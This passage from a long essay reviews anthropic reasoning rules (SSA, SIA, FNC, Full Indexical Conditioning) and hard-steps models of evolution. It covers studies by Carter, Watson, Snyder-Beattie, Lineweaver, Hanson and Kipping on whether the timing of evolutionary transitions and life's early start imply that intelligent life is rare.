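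In his reply, Neal distinguishes theories that differ in the size of the universe from theories that differ in how densely observers occur within it. He thinks our intuitions about the first kind of comparison are unreliable because it is too far from ordinary experience. For the second, he imagines beings who live in the atmosphere of every star, whether or not it has planets like Earth. He compares a theory in which Earth-like planets can form only in a special region containing 1% of the galaxy's stars with one in which they form everywhere. If the beings in our Sun don't know whether it is in the special region, they will take our existence as evidence against the restrictive theory by a factor of 100. We can talk to them and share everything we know, so it would be odd if we reached a different conclusion. SIA gives the same factor without the star-beings.

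Hard and Non-hard Intelligence differ in the density of observers, so the argument applies to them directly. But it does not refute SSA. Neal found that humans and star-beings also agree if they use SSA with a reference class that includes both. With that class, our existence leaves the odds almost unchanged if there are only a dozen star-beings per star, and counts against the restrictive theory by a factor of about 100 if star-beings vastly outnumber us. The argument does show that SSA users can't expect to agree if they give each kind of observer its own class.

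*How to Select Observers* (2020) makes a different distinction. If only one of the physicists' theories is true, the philosopher is not justified in favouring the one with more observers. If each theory holds in some regions of the universe, the philosopher is right to expect to be in a region with more observers, and SSA alone justifies this. Something similar could be true of evolution if intelligence evolves on 1 in 10 planets of one kind and 1 in 10^1000 of another, and both kinds are common. Nearly all observers would then live on the first kind. But Hard Intelligence is the claim that workable designs for intelligence are rare, and if that is true, it is probably true on every planet, so the presumptuous-philosopher objection still applies.

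### Conditioning on everything you know

Neal proposed replacing both rules with Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC). Under FNC, you condition on the fact that there exists someone with all your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher. You don't condition on the fact that this person is you, which philosophers call indexical information.

Suppose each observer has a tiny chance ε of having exactly your memories. With M observers, the chance that at least one has them is about Mε, as long as Mε is small, so doubling the number of observers doubles the probability of your evidence. This is why FNC usually agrees with SIA, though FNC doesn't need a reference class or a special assumption about existence. FNC also multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence by 10^1000, unless the universe is so large that someone with your memories would probably exist under both hypotheses.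 Neal estimated that such a universe would have to be about 10^30,000,000,000 times as large as the observable universe.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, objected that FNC faces its own version of the presumptuous philosopher problem. They put log-uniform priors on the chance that life arises on a suitable planet and on the chance that life then leads to observers. With these priors, FNC implies that someone who knows only their own memories should be 99.9% confident that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

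Their alternative, Full Indexical Conditioning, adds the chance that you, out of all the observers who exist, are the one whose evidence is under analysis. With M observers that chance is 1/M. Multiplying it by Mε gives ε, however many observers there are, provided that there is at least one. If there are N suitable planets, each with a chance p of producing observers, the probability of your evidence is therefore proportional to

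1 − (1 − p)^N

This is nearly constant until p falls below about 1/N. With a million planets, your existence is evidence against values of p well below one in a million, but it hardly distinguishes between one in a thousand and one in two. The result is close to SSA with a reference class of intelligent observers, and it shows how large the universe must be for Hard Intelligence to remain plausible given that we exist.

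Neal had anticipated this approach and found it mystical, because it seemed to give each observer a unique essence besides their memories. Brewer and colleagues answer that the approach requires only ignorance. They imagine a professor writing a program that analyses its user's memories. If there are N observers, the professor cannot predict which of them is using the program.

They also argue that the reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as it is large enough for the question. This works well for their example of a woman born in Wales who wants to estimate the populations of countries, but it is less convincing for evolution, where the answer depends on whether animals belong in the class. If the class includes all animals, the chance of selecting you is one over the number of animals, which is almost the same under Hard and Non-hard Intelligence. This removes the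 1/M that cancelled the number of intelligent observers, so Non-hard Intelligence is again favored by a factor of 10^1000.

### Choosing bets instead of probabilities

Many arguments for SIA involve a thought experiment about a woman called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put her to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. They then put her back to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Whenever she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. SSA, with Beauty's awakenings as the reference class, gives a probability of 1/2 that the coin lands heads. SIA gives 1/3, because tails leads to twice as many awakenings.

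If the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, the probability of heads rises to 2/3 under SSA and to 1/2 under SIA. Neal thinks 2/3 is ridiculous for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Bostrom has defended 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, arguing that the news changes her reference class.

Neal also appeals to betting. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins two dollars on tails and loses three on heads. She will refuse if she thinks heads and tails are equally likely. But if she always accepts, she will gain four dollars on tails and lose three on heads, so she will make money over many repetitions.

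Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argued that bets like this cannot settle the matter, because they depend on what Beauty cares about. Suppose that at each awakening she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin lands tails. If she cares about the total winnings of all her awakenings, a price of x pounds gives her an expected gain of

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 1.5x

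and she should pay up to 67p, as if the probability of tails were 2/3. If she cares about the average winnings per awakening, the expected gain is ½(1 − x) − ½x, and she should pay only up to 50p. A selfish Beauty could do either, depending on how she values a world in which someone just like her exists in her place.

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory therefore selects the best action without using the probability that you are one observer or another. You give each possible world the probability that an outsider would, then choose as if you were choosing for everyone whose decision is linked to yours. On Armstrong's analysis, a selfish presumptuous philosopher would bet at even odds. One who cared about everyone's total winnings would accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion philosophers would win the same bet. Armstrong argues that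 this is no longer paradoxical, since the extreme odds reflect how many people would benefit and not a strange confidence about physics.

Applied to evolution, this approach separates the question of how to act from the question of what to believe, which SIA combines. Someone who cares about the total welfare of all civilisations may have good reason to act as though intelligence were easy to evolve, because more civilisations would then face the same choice. But the probability they give to Hard Intelligence does not change. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* reaches a similar position by treating you as all your copies at once, so that you judge between hypotheses by their ordinary prior probabilities.

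Recent work has not settled the debate over the thought experiments that divided the field twenty years ago. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) continues efforts to connect beliefs about one's place in the world with theories of rational choice. Brewer and colleagues take a position close to SSA and accept that, under their method, solipsism best fits the evidence, though they consider that evidence weak.

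### What the choice means for evolution's difficulty

Suppose you initially think it equally likely that intelligence evolves on 1 in 10, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million planets with life. Under SSA with intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence leaves these probabilities unchanged. If any luck occurred in a part of evolution that engineers would have to repeat, there is a two-thirds chance that the evolution anchor should be at least 10,000 times higher. Under SIA, the probability of the 1 in 10 hypothesis rises to 99.9%, and the chance that a correction this large is needed falls to about 1 in 1,000.

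Someone who thinks the two rules are equally likely to be right is left with about a one-in-three chance that Earth was very lucky. At 90% confidence in SIA, it is still about 7%. The chance therefore depends largely on how much credence SSA deserves.

The choice of rule also determines how much the biological evidence matters. Shulman says SIA provides "almost an a priori argument" that intelligence is easy to evolve, since it would outweigh nearly any data. Under SSA the data can change the odds, but only moderately, so the answer also depends on prior beliefs. The dates of evolutionary transitions and the abilities of other animals are therefore most informative for people who reject SIA or are unsure about it.

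## What the dates of major transitions show

Most researchers who have studied the dates assumed that intelligence needed some hard steps and estimated how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead started with a list of evolutionary changes and estimated how long each would take on average. Both approaches follow SSA with intelligent beings as the reference class.

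### How many hard steps

In the hard-steps model, the time left in the window is on average as long as the gap between steps, which gives a simple rule:

number of hard steps ≈ time used so far ÷ time left

This is why Carter's estimate rose when the expected future shrank. The rule divides the time used by the time left, so with about 5 billion years used, it gives one step if 5 billion years are left and five if only 1 billion are left.

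In his 2007 paper, Carter compared the new number with the fossil record. He took four transitions from the palaeobiologist J. W. Schopf: cyanobacteria (bacteria that release oxygen by photosynthesis) about 3.5 billion years ago, eukaryotes by 1.8 billion and possibly as early as 2.5 billion, sexual reproduction about 1.2 billion, and large animals about 0.6 billion. He added the origin of life and human civilisation, for a total of six. The gaps between Schopf's transitions ranged from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years and averaged 0.8 billion, close to the time left.

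Carter was unsure whether the origin of life was a hard step, because it seems to have happened too soon after Earth became habitable to be one. He proposed that if life began on Earth, its origin was probably easy and there were five hard steps. If it began on Mars, which may have been habitable earlier, and reached Earth on meteorites, there was time for its origin to be a sixth. He added that two steps would be more likely if Earth will stay habitable for another 2 billion years or more.

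Watson (2008), in *Implications of an Anthropic Model of Evolution for Emergence of Complex Life*, assumed that about 4 billion years of Earth's habitable period had passed and 1 billion remained. His best guess was four steps, with fewer than ten in any case. The four were probably the first bacteria, complex cells, the specialised cells in complex organisms, and intelligent life with language.

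Waltham (2017), in *Star Masses and Star-Planet Distances for Earth-like Habitability*, found that if intelligence arrived 4 billion years into a 5-billion-year window, its timing fell within the 95% range predicted for any number of steps from 1 to 16. He then added the origin of life as the first step and assumed that it took at most 0.7 billion years. With four steps, the model gives a 43% chance of life by its assumed date and a 49% chance of intelligence by now, so both events come near the middle of their expected ranges. With twelve steps, the chances are 81% and 7%. Waltham concluded that there were probably three to six steps and almost certainly no more than twelve.

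That upper limit is less well supported than it looks. For each number of steps, Waltham calculated the probability that each event would fall at least as far from its expected date as it did, multiplied the two probabilities, and kept the number if the product exceeded 5%. But a product of two such probabilities falls below 5% by chance about one time in five. Fisher's method, the usual correction, puts the limit back at about 16, so the date of life's origin does little to lower it.

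Waltham's result also depends on the dates assumed. If only 0.5 billion years remain and life appeared within 0.2 billion years, the best fit rises to seven steps. If 1.5 billion years remain and the oldest secure evidence of life is 1.9 billion years old, only two to four steps fit.

Waltham points out that cancer researchers use the same mathematics. In their multistage model, a tumour forms only after a cell has acquired several rare mutations, and they have tested the model successfully against cancer statistics. Those tests are a good reason to trust the formula for rare events in sequence, but they don't show that intelligence evolved through such a sequence.

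Recent estimates of a longer future for life on Earth point to fewer steps. In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) used three-dimensional climate models and suggested that some plants could survive with less carbon dioxide than the usual limit of 10 parts per million. They estimated that photosynthetic life could last another 1.8 billion years, almost until Earth loses its oceans. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) had also argued for a longer future.

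Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, argued that some steps changed the whole planet, for instance by adding oxygen to the air, and that the next step could not occur until the change was well advanced. After allowing for delays totaling about 1.5 billion years, he lowered his earlier best fit from four steps to between two and three, including the emergence of humans.

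The rule above shows how much each assumption matters:

| Assumption | Time used, less delays (Gyr) | Time left (Gyr) | Best-fitting number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth stays habitable as long as the Sun burns steadily | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| About 1 billion years left | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Window of 5.5 billion years, starting with the oceans | 4.4 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Same start, but plants last another 1.8 billion years | 4.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
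| Window of 5.5 billion years, with 1.5 billion years of delays | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Both revisions | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Someone who accepts both revisions should therefore expect one or two hard steps, much as Carter did in 1983. Intelligence could still be hard to evolve, since we can't infer how hard each step was from the number of steps. The lower number is also uncertain, because Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall showed that catastrophes can squeeze several hard steps into a short period and make them look like one.

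### From dates to waiting times

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues considered four transitions: the origin of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence. They chose these because our evolution required all four and because biologists are very uncertain about how often they occur. In their main version, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, the first three transitions occurred 3.8, 1.8 and 1.2 billion years ago, and the fourth is dated to the present. The waits were therefore 0.4, 2.0, 0.6 and 1.2 billion years. The habitable window lasts 5.2 billion years, so 1 billion years remain.

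The average waiting time of each transition had a log-uniform prior. The lower bound was 10^-14 billion years, or about five minutes, roughly the shortest time in which bacteria can divide. The upper bound was 10^10 billion years, hundreds of millions of times the present age of the universe.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defended the upper bound by noting that a change may depend on a particular combination of unlikely events. If it needs 100 independent conditions to be met at once, each with an even chance, about one attempt in 10^30 will succeed. A protein of 300 units can fold in more than 10^285 ways, so random search would practically never find the right one. Real proteins fold within seconds because evolution has favoured sequences that steer folding towards the right shape. Natural selection could not do this before life began.

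They saw similar problems in later transitions. A simple cell had to acquire the bacterium that became the mitochondrion (the part of a eukaryotic cell that supplies its energy), but only eukaryotes have the machinery for engulfing other cells. The host then had to survive an influx of disruptive DNA before it had evolved a nucleus for protection. Language might have needed a chance combination of mutations that were useless separately, although some researchers think it evolved gradually by natural selection, as the eye did. These examples suggest that immense waits are possible, but they don't show that a wait of 10^18 years is as plausible as one of 10^9 years, which the log-uniform prior assumes.

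The next ingredient is the likelihood, which measures how well each set of average waits fits the dates. If the average waits are β₁ to βₙ, the probability density of the observed waits t₁ to tₙ is

(1/β₁)e^(−t₁/β₁) × … × (1/βₙ)e^(−tₙ/βₙ)

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divided this by the chance that all n transitions happen before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The division corrects for the selection effect, because nobody is there to date the transitions on planets where they didn't all happen in time.

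### A worked example under both rules

Suppose that intelligence needs four steps and that each has the same average wait of W billion years. On Earth the steps came 1.1 billion years apart, over 4.4 billion years of a 5.5-billion-year window. The probability density of these dates is e^(−4.4/W)/W⁴.

When W is very long, the chance that all four steps fit into the window is close to 5.5⁴/(24W⁴). Dividing by this chance cancels W⁴, so the likelihood approaches 24/5.5⁴, or about 0.026, as W grows.

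The table compares several values of W. The third column includes the division, as SSA requires, and is scaled so that the value for an endless wait is 1. The last column leaves out the division, as SIA requires, and is scaled so that the best value is 1.

| Average wait per step (Gyr) | Chance that all four steps fit in the window | Likelihood under SSA | Likelihood under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
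| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 3 × 10^-14 | 6 × 10^-14 |
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 1.1 | 73% | 0.65 | 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^-11 | 1.00 | 8 × 10^-11 |

Under SSA, an average wait of 0.1 billion years per step is about 3 × 10^13 times less likely than an endless one, because four such steps would normally take 0.4 billion years rather than 4.4 billion. An average wait of 1 billion years, which would let four planets in five produce intelligence, is only 1.7 times less likely than an endless one.

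As with Carter's argument from a single date, the conclusion also depends on the prior. With a log-uniform prior on W that stops at 10^10 billion years, the dates imply about a 10% chance that W is below 10 billion years. If the prior stops at 100 billion years, the same dates imply about a 50% chance.

SIA also multiplies by the chance that all four steps fit in the window, which cancels the division. The likelihood is then e^(−4.4/W)/W⁴, which peaks at 1.1 billion years, the average gap between the steps on Earth. A wait of 10 billion years is about 190 times less likely, and a wait of 1,000 billion years is more than 10 billion times less likely. Under SIA, the dates almost entirely determine the answer, and the upper end of the prior hardly affects it.

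Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also applied SIA to their model and found that it ruled out extremely slow rates. They set SIA aside because of implications like those in the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, but acknowledged that if SIA is correct, it undermines their result.

### The results of the full study

The study let each transition have its own average wait, and did the calculation for several lists of transitions. For each list, the table gives the probability that an Earth-like planet's chance of completing the transitions in time exceeds a certain level. The first figure in each cell uses only the prior, and the second also uses the dates.

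| Transitions on the list | Chance above 1% | Chance above 1 in 10^12 | Chance above 1 in 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 6% | 84% → 30% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction, intelligence | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

When it includes all four transitions, the study gives an 89% probability that the chance of intelligent life evolving on a given planet is below 1 in 10^24. Since the observable universe has at most about 10^24 stars, we would then probably be the only intelligent species in it.

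Much of this comes from the prior. About 14 of its 24 orders of magnitude are waits shorter than a billion years, and the dates rule out most of these. The remaining ten orders of magnitude fit the dates about equally well. Intelligence is reasonably likely to evolve only if every transition has a wait near the bottom of that range. Each extra transition cuts the probability of this by a factor of about ten, so a longer list makes intelligence look less likely almost whatever the dates are. The priors for different transitions are also independent, so evidence that one was easy would not make the others look easier. Someone who thinks natural selection is generally good or generally bad at this kind of problem would want to link the priors.

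Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how low the upper bound on each transition's average wait would have to be to change their conclusion. With four transitions, even odds that the chance of success exceeds 1% require a bound of about 10 billion years, and even odds that it exceeds 10% require about 4 billion. With two transitions, the bounds are about 63 billion and 16 billion years. They considered such limits far too strict given how little we know. That judgment is reasonable for the origin of life, but less so for sexual reproduction if it could have evolved through a series of small improvements.

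They also tested how far better or different evidence could change the result:

- Earlier fossils would help only if they were very early. Eukaryotes dating back 3 billion years would still be compatible with an average wait of more than 1,000 billion years. Life would have to have appeared within about 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable to show that its origin isn't extremely rare.
- Uncertain dates make the result weaker. In a version with only life and eukaryotes, fixed dates gave a 4% probability that the chance of success exceeds 1%. When the researchers allowed life to take anything from 0 to 900 million years and eukaryotes from 800 to 2,800 million, this rose to 16%.
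- Environmental delays didn't overturn it. The researchers made intelligence impossible until vertebrates lived on land, and land vertebrates impossible until oxygen was plentiful. More than 60% of the probability still lay on a chance below 1 in 10^12.
- A second independent origin would matter far more. A transition with an average wait of 1,000 billion years has only about one chance in 500 of happening again within 2 billion years, so finding that it had happened twice would count strongly against such a long wait. Multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, which is why they left it off the list.

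### Would other planets need the same steps?

In a review of the study in the journal Inference, the astronomer Charles Lineweaver compared Earth to a crow that has 50 minutes to solve a set of puzzles of unknown difficulty and is 40 minutes in. The puzzles it solved quickly are probably easy, and the ones that took longest are probably hard.

This comparison leaves out the selection effect. If we observed only crows that solved every puzzle in time, the hard puzzles and the nearly impossible ones would seem to take about equally long, like the two hardest of Hanson's locks.

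Lineweaver objected mainly to the assumption that intelligent life elsewhere must pass through similar transitions. On Earth, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and human-like intelligence each arose in only one of hundreds of major lineages, our own. He saw no reason to expect them on other planets, where evolution would take its own course. Using their dates to predict evolution elsewhere would be like using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to predict when the same shift will happen on another planet. Eyes and wings did evolve repeatedly, but only among eukaryotes, which inherited much of the necessary machinery from a common ancestor.

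Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already answered part of this. If a much easier route to intelligence existed, most observers would have taken it, and we should expect to find it in our own past. This answer, like the rest of their argument, assumes that we are typical observers. Their argument requires only that other routes are not much easier than ours, not that aliens reproduce sexually.

Hanson replied to Lineweaver in a letter to Inference (2022). Let R be a planet's chance of producing life at our level of technology. R may differ between planets, and since planets with higher R are proportionally more likely to produce such life, Earth is like a random draw from all planets, weighted by R. If we could estimate R for Earth, we would learn roughly what it is on other planets that produced such life, and from that something about planets in general.

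Hanson's example uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of R follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Weighting by R multiplies the median by e^(σ²). If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the median among successful planets is about 200 times higher than among all planets, and only one successful planet in 500 has an R more than about 1,200 times above or below that median. So if R was tiny on Earth, it is probably even smaller on a typical planet. Hanson also argued that the absence of visible alien civilisations sets a separate limit on R.

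In his answer, Lineweaver rejected the category of "advanced life" because it has only one member on Earth. He restated Hanson's argument with species in place of planets. In that version, our species succeeded and all the others had zero chance, since tens of millions of years of evolution on continents without human ancestors never produced humans. He compared the question to asking how likely Asian elephants are to evolve on another planet, and said that their evolution here is no reason to expect them there.

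This is convincing if the question is whether *Homo sapiens* would evolve again. Hanson was asking about any species that could control nuclear power and fly into space, whatever its body or ancestry, and that is the relevant question for the difficulty of evolving intelligence. Lineweaver's evidence still bears on it, because no other lineage on Earth has built spacecraft either, but that doesn't show that none of them could have, given more time. Both men expect intelligence like ours to be rare, but they disagree about whether the dates of transitions on Earth can help to show it.

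### Choosing the steps after the fact

The list of steps is another weak point, because researchers draw it up already knowing the outcome. Many have started from the "major transitions in evolution", which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified in 1995 as changes in how living things store and transmit information. Later biologists narrowed the idea to cases where independent organisms combine into a larger one, as when two simple cells became the first eukaryote.

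Mills and colleagues call it a "category error" to use these transitions as a list of hard steps. The newer definition of a major transition includes the colonies of naked mole-rats and the Portuguese man o' war, a floating colony of jellyfish-like animals, neither of which has anything to do with human origins. It excludes language and oxygen-producing photosynthesis. A major transition also doesn't have to be improbable. Watson agrees that many major transitions were not hard steps, and that some hard steps may not be major transitions.

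Researchers therefore select which transitions to count, and their choices differ. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues included sexual reproduction but not oxygen-releasing photosynthesis. Mills and colleagues surveyed earlier proposals and found that the most popular candidates were the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*, which leaves out sexual reproduction. Watson's 2025 scenario includes only photosynthesis, eukaryotes and humans.

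The popular candidates for hard steps are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts. Mills and colleagues, who are critics of the model, found that the gaps average 0.84 billion years and that the longest is only two to three times the shortest. But researchers chose the candidates partly for their even spacing, so the list would fit the model whether or not the steps were hard. Watson excludes all but one of any cluster of early transitions because several hard steps so close together would be unlikely under the model. Carter noticed that two of Earth's four geological eons were about twice as long as the others, and assigned two steps to each of the long ones.

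The fit may even be too good. The gaps between the popular candidates have a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion years, whereas five dates chosen at random from the same window would typically give about 0.7 billion. The candidates are thus more evenly spaced than the hard-steps model predicts, as we should expect if they were chosen partly for their even spacing.

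## The early origin of life

Life was present on Earth within a few hundred million years of the first oceans, and perhaps much sooner. People often take this to show that life starts easily on planets like ours, since an event that needs extraordinary luck would be unlikely to happen so early. Life could have begun later, so its early start can count as evidence in a way that our existence alone cannot. But observers may take billions of years to evolve after life begins, so planets where life begins late may never have any. The strength of the evidence depends on how one accounts for this selection effect.

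### The lottery argument

Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common …?*, compared the origin of life to a daily lottery with an unknown chance of winning, q. Suppose we pick a gambler at random from a group who have all won at least once within twelve days, and he tells us that he won within the first three. A win that early had only about one chance in four if q is tiny, but was almost certain if q is large. They calculated that, if every value of q between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the early win makes it 95% probable that q is above 12%.

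For Earth, a "day" is the longest time that life could have taken to appear. They estimated that giant impacts had prevented life for roughly the first 0.5 billion years and that life had existed for about 4.0 billion years. Since Earth is 4.57 billion years old, this leaves about 0.1 billion years for life to begin, or at most 0.6 billion given the uncertainties. They then assumed that life could have taken up to twice this maximum and still led to us. They concluded, with 95% confidence, that life has begun on more than 13% of Earth-like planets older than about a billion years.

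Most of that 13% comes from the starting assumption. The chance that someone who won within two days had already won on the first is

q / (1 − (1 − q)²) = 1 / (2 − q)

which is 1/2 when q is close to 0, and 1 when q is 1. The early date therefore favours easy life over extremely rare life by a factor of only two. Before taking the date into account, the uniform prior already implies with 95% confidence that life begins on more than about 10% of such planets. The date raises this figure from 10% to 13%.

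Brewer (2008) made the same criticism in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, years before he developed Full Indexical Conditioning. He argued that Lineweaver and Davis had unwittingly made overconfident assumptions, and that Earth might still have the only life in the universe, in which case we would have been "moderately lucky, but not obscenely so" to see such an early start.

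Lineweaver and Davis also argued that the slow evolution of observers doesn't select for an early start. If life had begun a billion years later, we would have evolved a billion years later and found that the Earth was 5.57 billion years old. But if Earth has about 1 billion habitable years left, a longer delay would have left nobody to measure its age. They recognised that life might have had to begin within the first one or two billion years, which is one reason they allowed it only twice the maximum time.

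### How much time observers need

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, put the time that observers need into the calculation. In their model, life starts at a constant rate λ once a planet becomes suitable. Let a be the time within which life began on Earth, and let b be the longest it could have taken while still leaving enough time for observers to evolve by now. The probability of a start within a, given a start within b, is

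(1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))

If λ is very large, this probability is close to 1. If λ is very small, it is close to a/b, because a single lucky event is equally likely at any moment. So life's early start can favour a high rate over a very low one by at most a factor of b/a.

Spiegel and Turner tried several sets of dates:

| Life began within | Observers need at least | Longest life could have taken | Factor favouring a high rate |
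|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million years | 1 billion years | 3.0 billion years | 300 |
| 200 million years | 1 billion years | 3.0 billion years | 15 |
| 800 million years | 3.1 billion years | 0.9 billion years | 1.1 |

No direct evidence supports the first row, which they included only as a hypothetical. The third row is compatible with the data. They got the same factor of 1.1 by assuming that observers need 2 billion years but that life can start only while a planet is young.

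The choice of prior affects the result even in the second row. Spiegel and Turner used a log-uniform prior for λ from 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years, and found a 12% chance that life starts less than once per billion years. If the prior extends down to 10^-22, a rate at which life would arise roughly once in the observable universe, that chance rises to more than a third. They also tried a prior uniform in λ, which strongly favours high rates, and one uniform in the average waiting time, 1/λ, which strongly favours low rates. The date of life's origin barely changed either distribution. Lineweaver and Davis's prior is nearly the same as the one uniform in λ when q is small.

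If the rate varies between planets, Hanson's point about planets that produce advanced life also applies, and Earth's rate is probably higher than a typical planet's.

As with other transitions, a second, independent origin would be much better evidence. Suppose that Mars was habitable for half a billion years and that life arose there without any transfer from Earth. If λ is 0.001 per billion years on both planets, the chance of life arising on Mars in that time was only 1 in 2,000. If λ is a million times lower, so is the chance. A second origin on Earth would count too, but we can learn less from its absence if existing life has destroyed the conditions for another start, a possibility the next section considers.

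### Letting both rates vary

Spiegel and Turner had to choose how long observers need to evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, instead treated the evolution of intelligence as a second random process that begins once life exists and has its own unknown rate. Both processes have to finish within the habitable window. He took this window to run from 4.404 billion years ago, when zircon crystals suggest that there was liquid water, to 0.9 billion years from now, when he expected plants to die out. Its length, T, is 5.304 billion years.

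Intelligence can't be very fast in this model, since it took billions of years here. Kipping therefore compared two cases in which intelligence is slow, one where life starts quickly and one where it too is slow. The hard-steps model gives the result directly. If only intelligence is slow, our arrival is equally likely at any time in the window, so its probability density is 1/T. If both are slow, their dates are like two darts thrown at a line of length T. The density for an arrival now, with life starting within the first t billion years, is then 2t/T². Dividing the first by the second gives

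odds in favour of a fast start = T / (2t)

The oldest fossils that Kipping considered undisputed are 3.465 billion years old, so t is 0.939 billion years and the odds are 2.8 to 1. Carbon inside 4.1-billion-year-old zircons might also come from living things, though this is controversial. If it does, t is 0.304 billion years and the odds are 8.7 to 1. Kipping found that allowing intelligence to evolve faster only increases these odds, so he presented them as minimums. He found odds of only about 3 to 2 in favor of the view that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were rerun.

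These odds compare two extreme cases, starting from equal probabilities, so someone who began as a sceptic would end up with lower odds.

Kipping also calculated the odds with a full prior, which he defined over the fraction f of reruns in which the process succeeds in time. Its density is proportional to

1 / √(f(1 − f))

This prior puts most weight near 0 and 1 and treats the two ends alike. He called it objective because it needs no arbitrary upper or lower limit on the rates. The odds hardly changed, at 3.1 to 1 for the fossils and 9.5 to 1 for the zircons. But the prior is less neutral about very rare life than it seems, because it gives only a 0.06% chance that f is below one in a million. The log-uniform prior that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for each transition gives about 14%.

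### A common ancestor 4.2 billion years old

Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, updated the odds after a new estimate of when the last universal common ancestor (LUCA) lived. LUCA is the most recent organism from which all living cells descend, so life must have begun even earlier.

Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, dated LUCA with a molecular clock. They used five pairs of genes that arose by duplication before LUCA, so its descendants inherited both copies. Each later split between lineages therefore appears twice in the family tree, once for each copy. Both appearances must have the same date, so each fossil can be used twice. They had 13 calibrations and allowed LUCA any age between 2.95 billion years, based on chemical signs of oxygen-producing microbes, and 4.51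 billion, when the Moon-forming impact would have sterilised the planet. Some earlier studies had assumed that LUCA must be younger than a heavy bombardment 3.7 to 3.9 billion years ago, but Moody and colleagues considered the evidence for that bombardment too weak to set a limit. They estimated that LUCA lived about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion.

That date leaves only about 0.2 billion years between the oceans and LUCA. Kipping's formula then gives odds of 13 to 1 in favour of a fast start, above the level of 10 to 1 that statisticians conventionally call strong evidence. He tested the assumptions:

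- If the biosphere lasts another 1.8 billion years instead of 0.9 billion, the odds rise to about 15 to 1. They stay above 11 to 1 for any future lifespan.
- If an unknown civilisation had already existed 535 million years ago, they would still be at least 10 to 1.
- If life began on Mars and travelled to Earth, they would be at least 9 to 1, or 10.5 to 1 with the longer lifespan.

Kipping noted that the result depends on LUCA's date, which may not hold up under scrutiny. He added that it applies only to places like the early Earth, and that such places may be rare.

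The date has several weaknesses. When Moody and colleagues combined the results of their different methods, the range widened to 3.94 to 4.52 billion years, and at the younger end the odds fall below 6 to 1. Clocks for early life are also hard to calibrate because, as *Challenges in Assembling the Dated Tree of Life* points out, usable fossils of single-celled organisms older than a billion years are rare. Another molecular-clock study, *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems*, began by allowing LUCA any age from 3.5 to 4.4 billion years. At 3.5 billion, the odds would be about 3 to 1.

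*Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets* raises a more basic problem. It applies standard clocks to the genes for the enzymes that attach amino acids to RNA, a step in making proteins. Without the rule that the genes had to be younger than the Earth, the clocks implied that life was at least 3 billion years older than the planet. This absurd result suggests that the genes did not change at a steady average rate, as the clocks assume. If genes changed faster in the earliest period, such clocks would also tend to make LUCA too old. Two of the five gene pairs used to date LUCA code for enzymes of this kind. Moody and colleagues got compatible dates when they left out each gene in turn, which is somewhat reassuring about those enzymes, but the worry remains because all five pairs go back to the same early period.

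LUCA also seems to have been advanced. Moody and colleagues estimated that it had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria have, and an early defence against viruses. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) calls this combination of age and complexity perplexing. If the date is right, evolution went from the first life to something like a modern microbe in about 200 million years, so either many early steps were easy or several hard ones happened in quick succession. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's catastrophe model could produce hard steps in quick succession if early life was fragile.

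### Why the later steps matter

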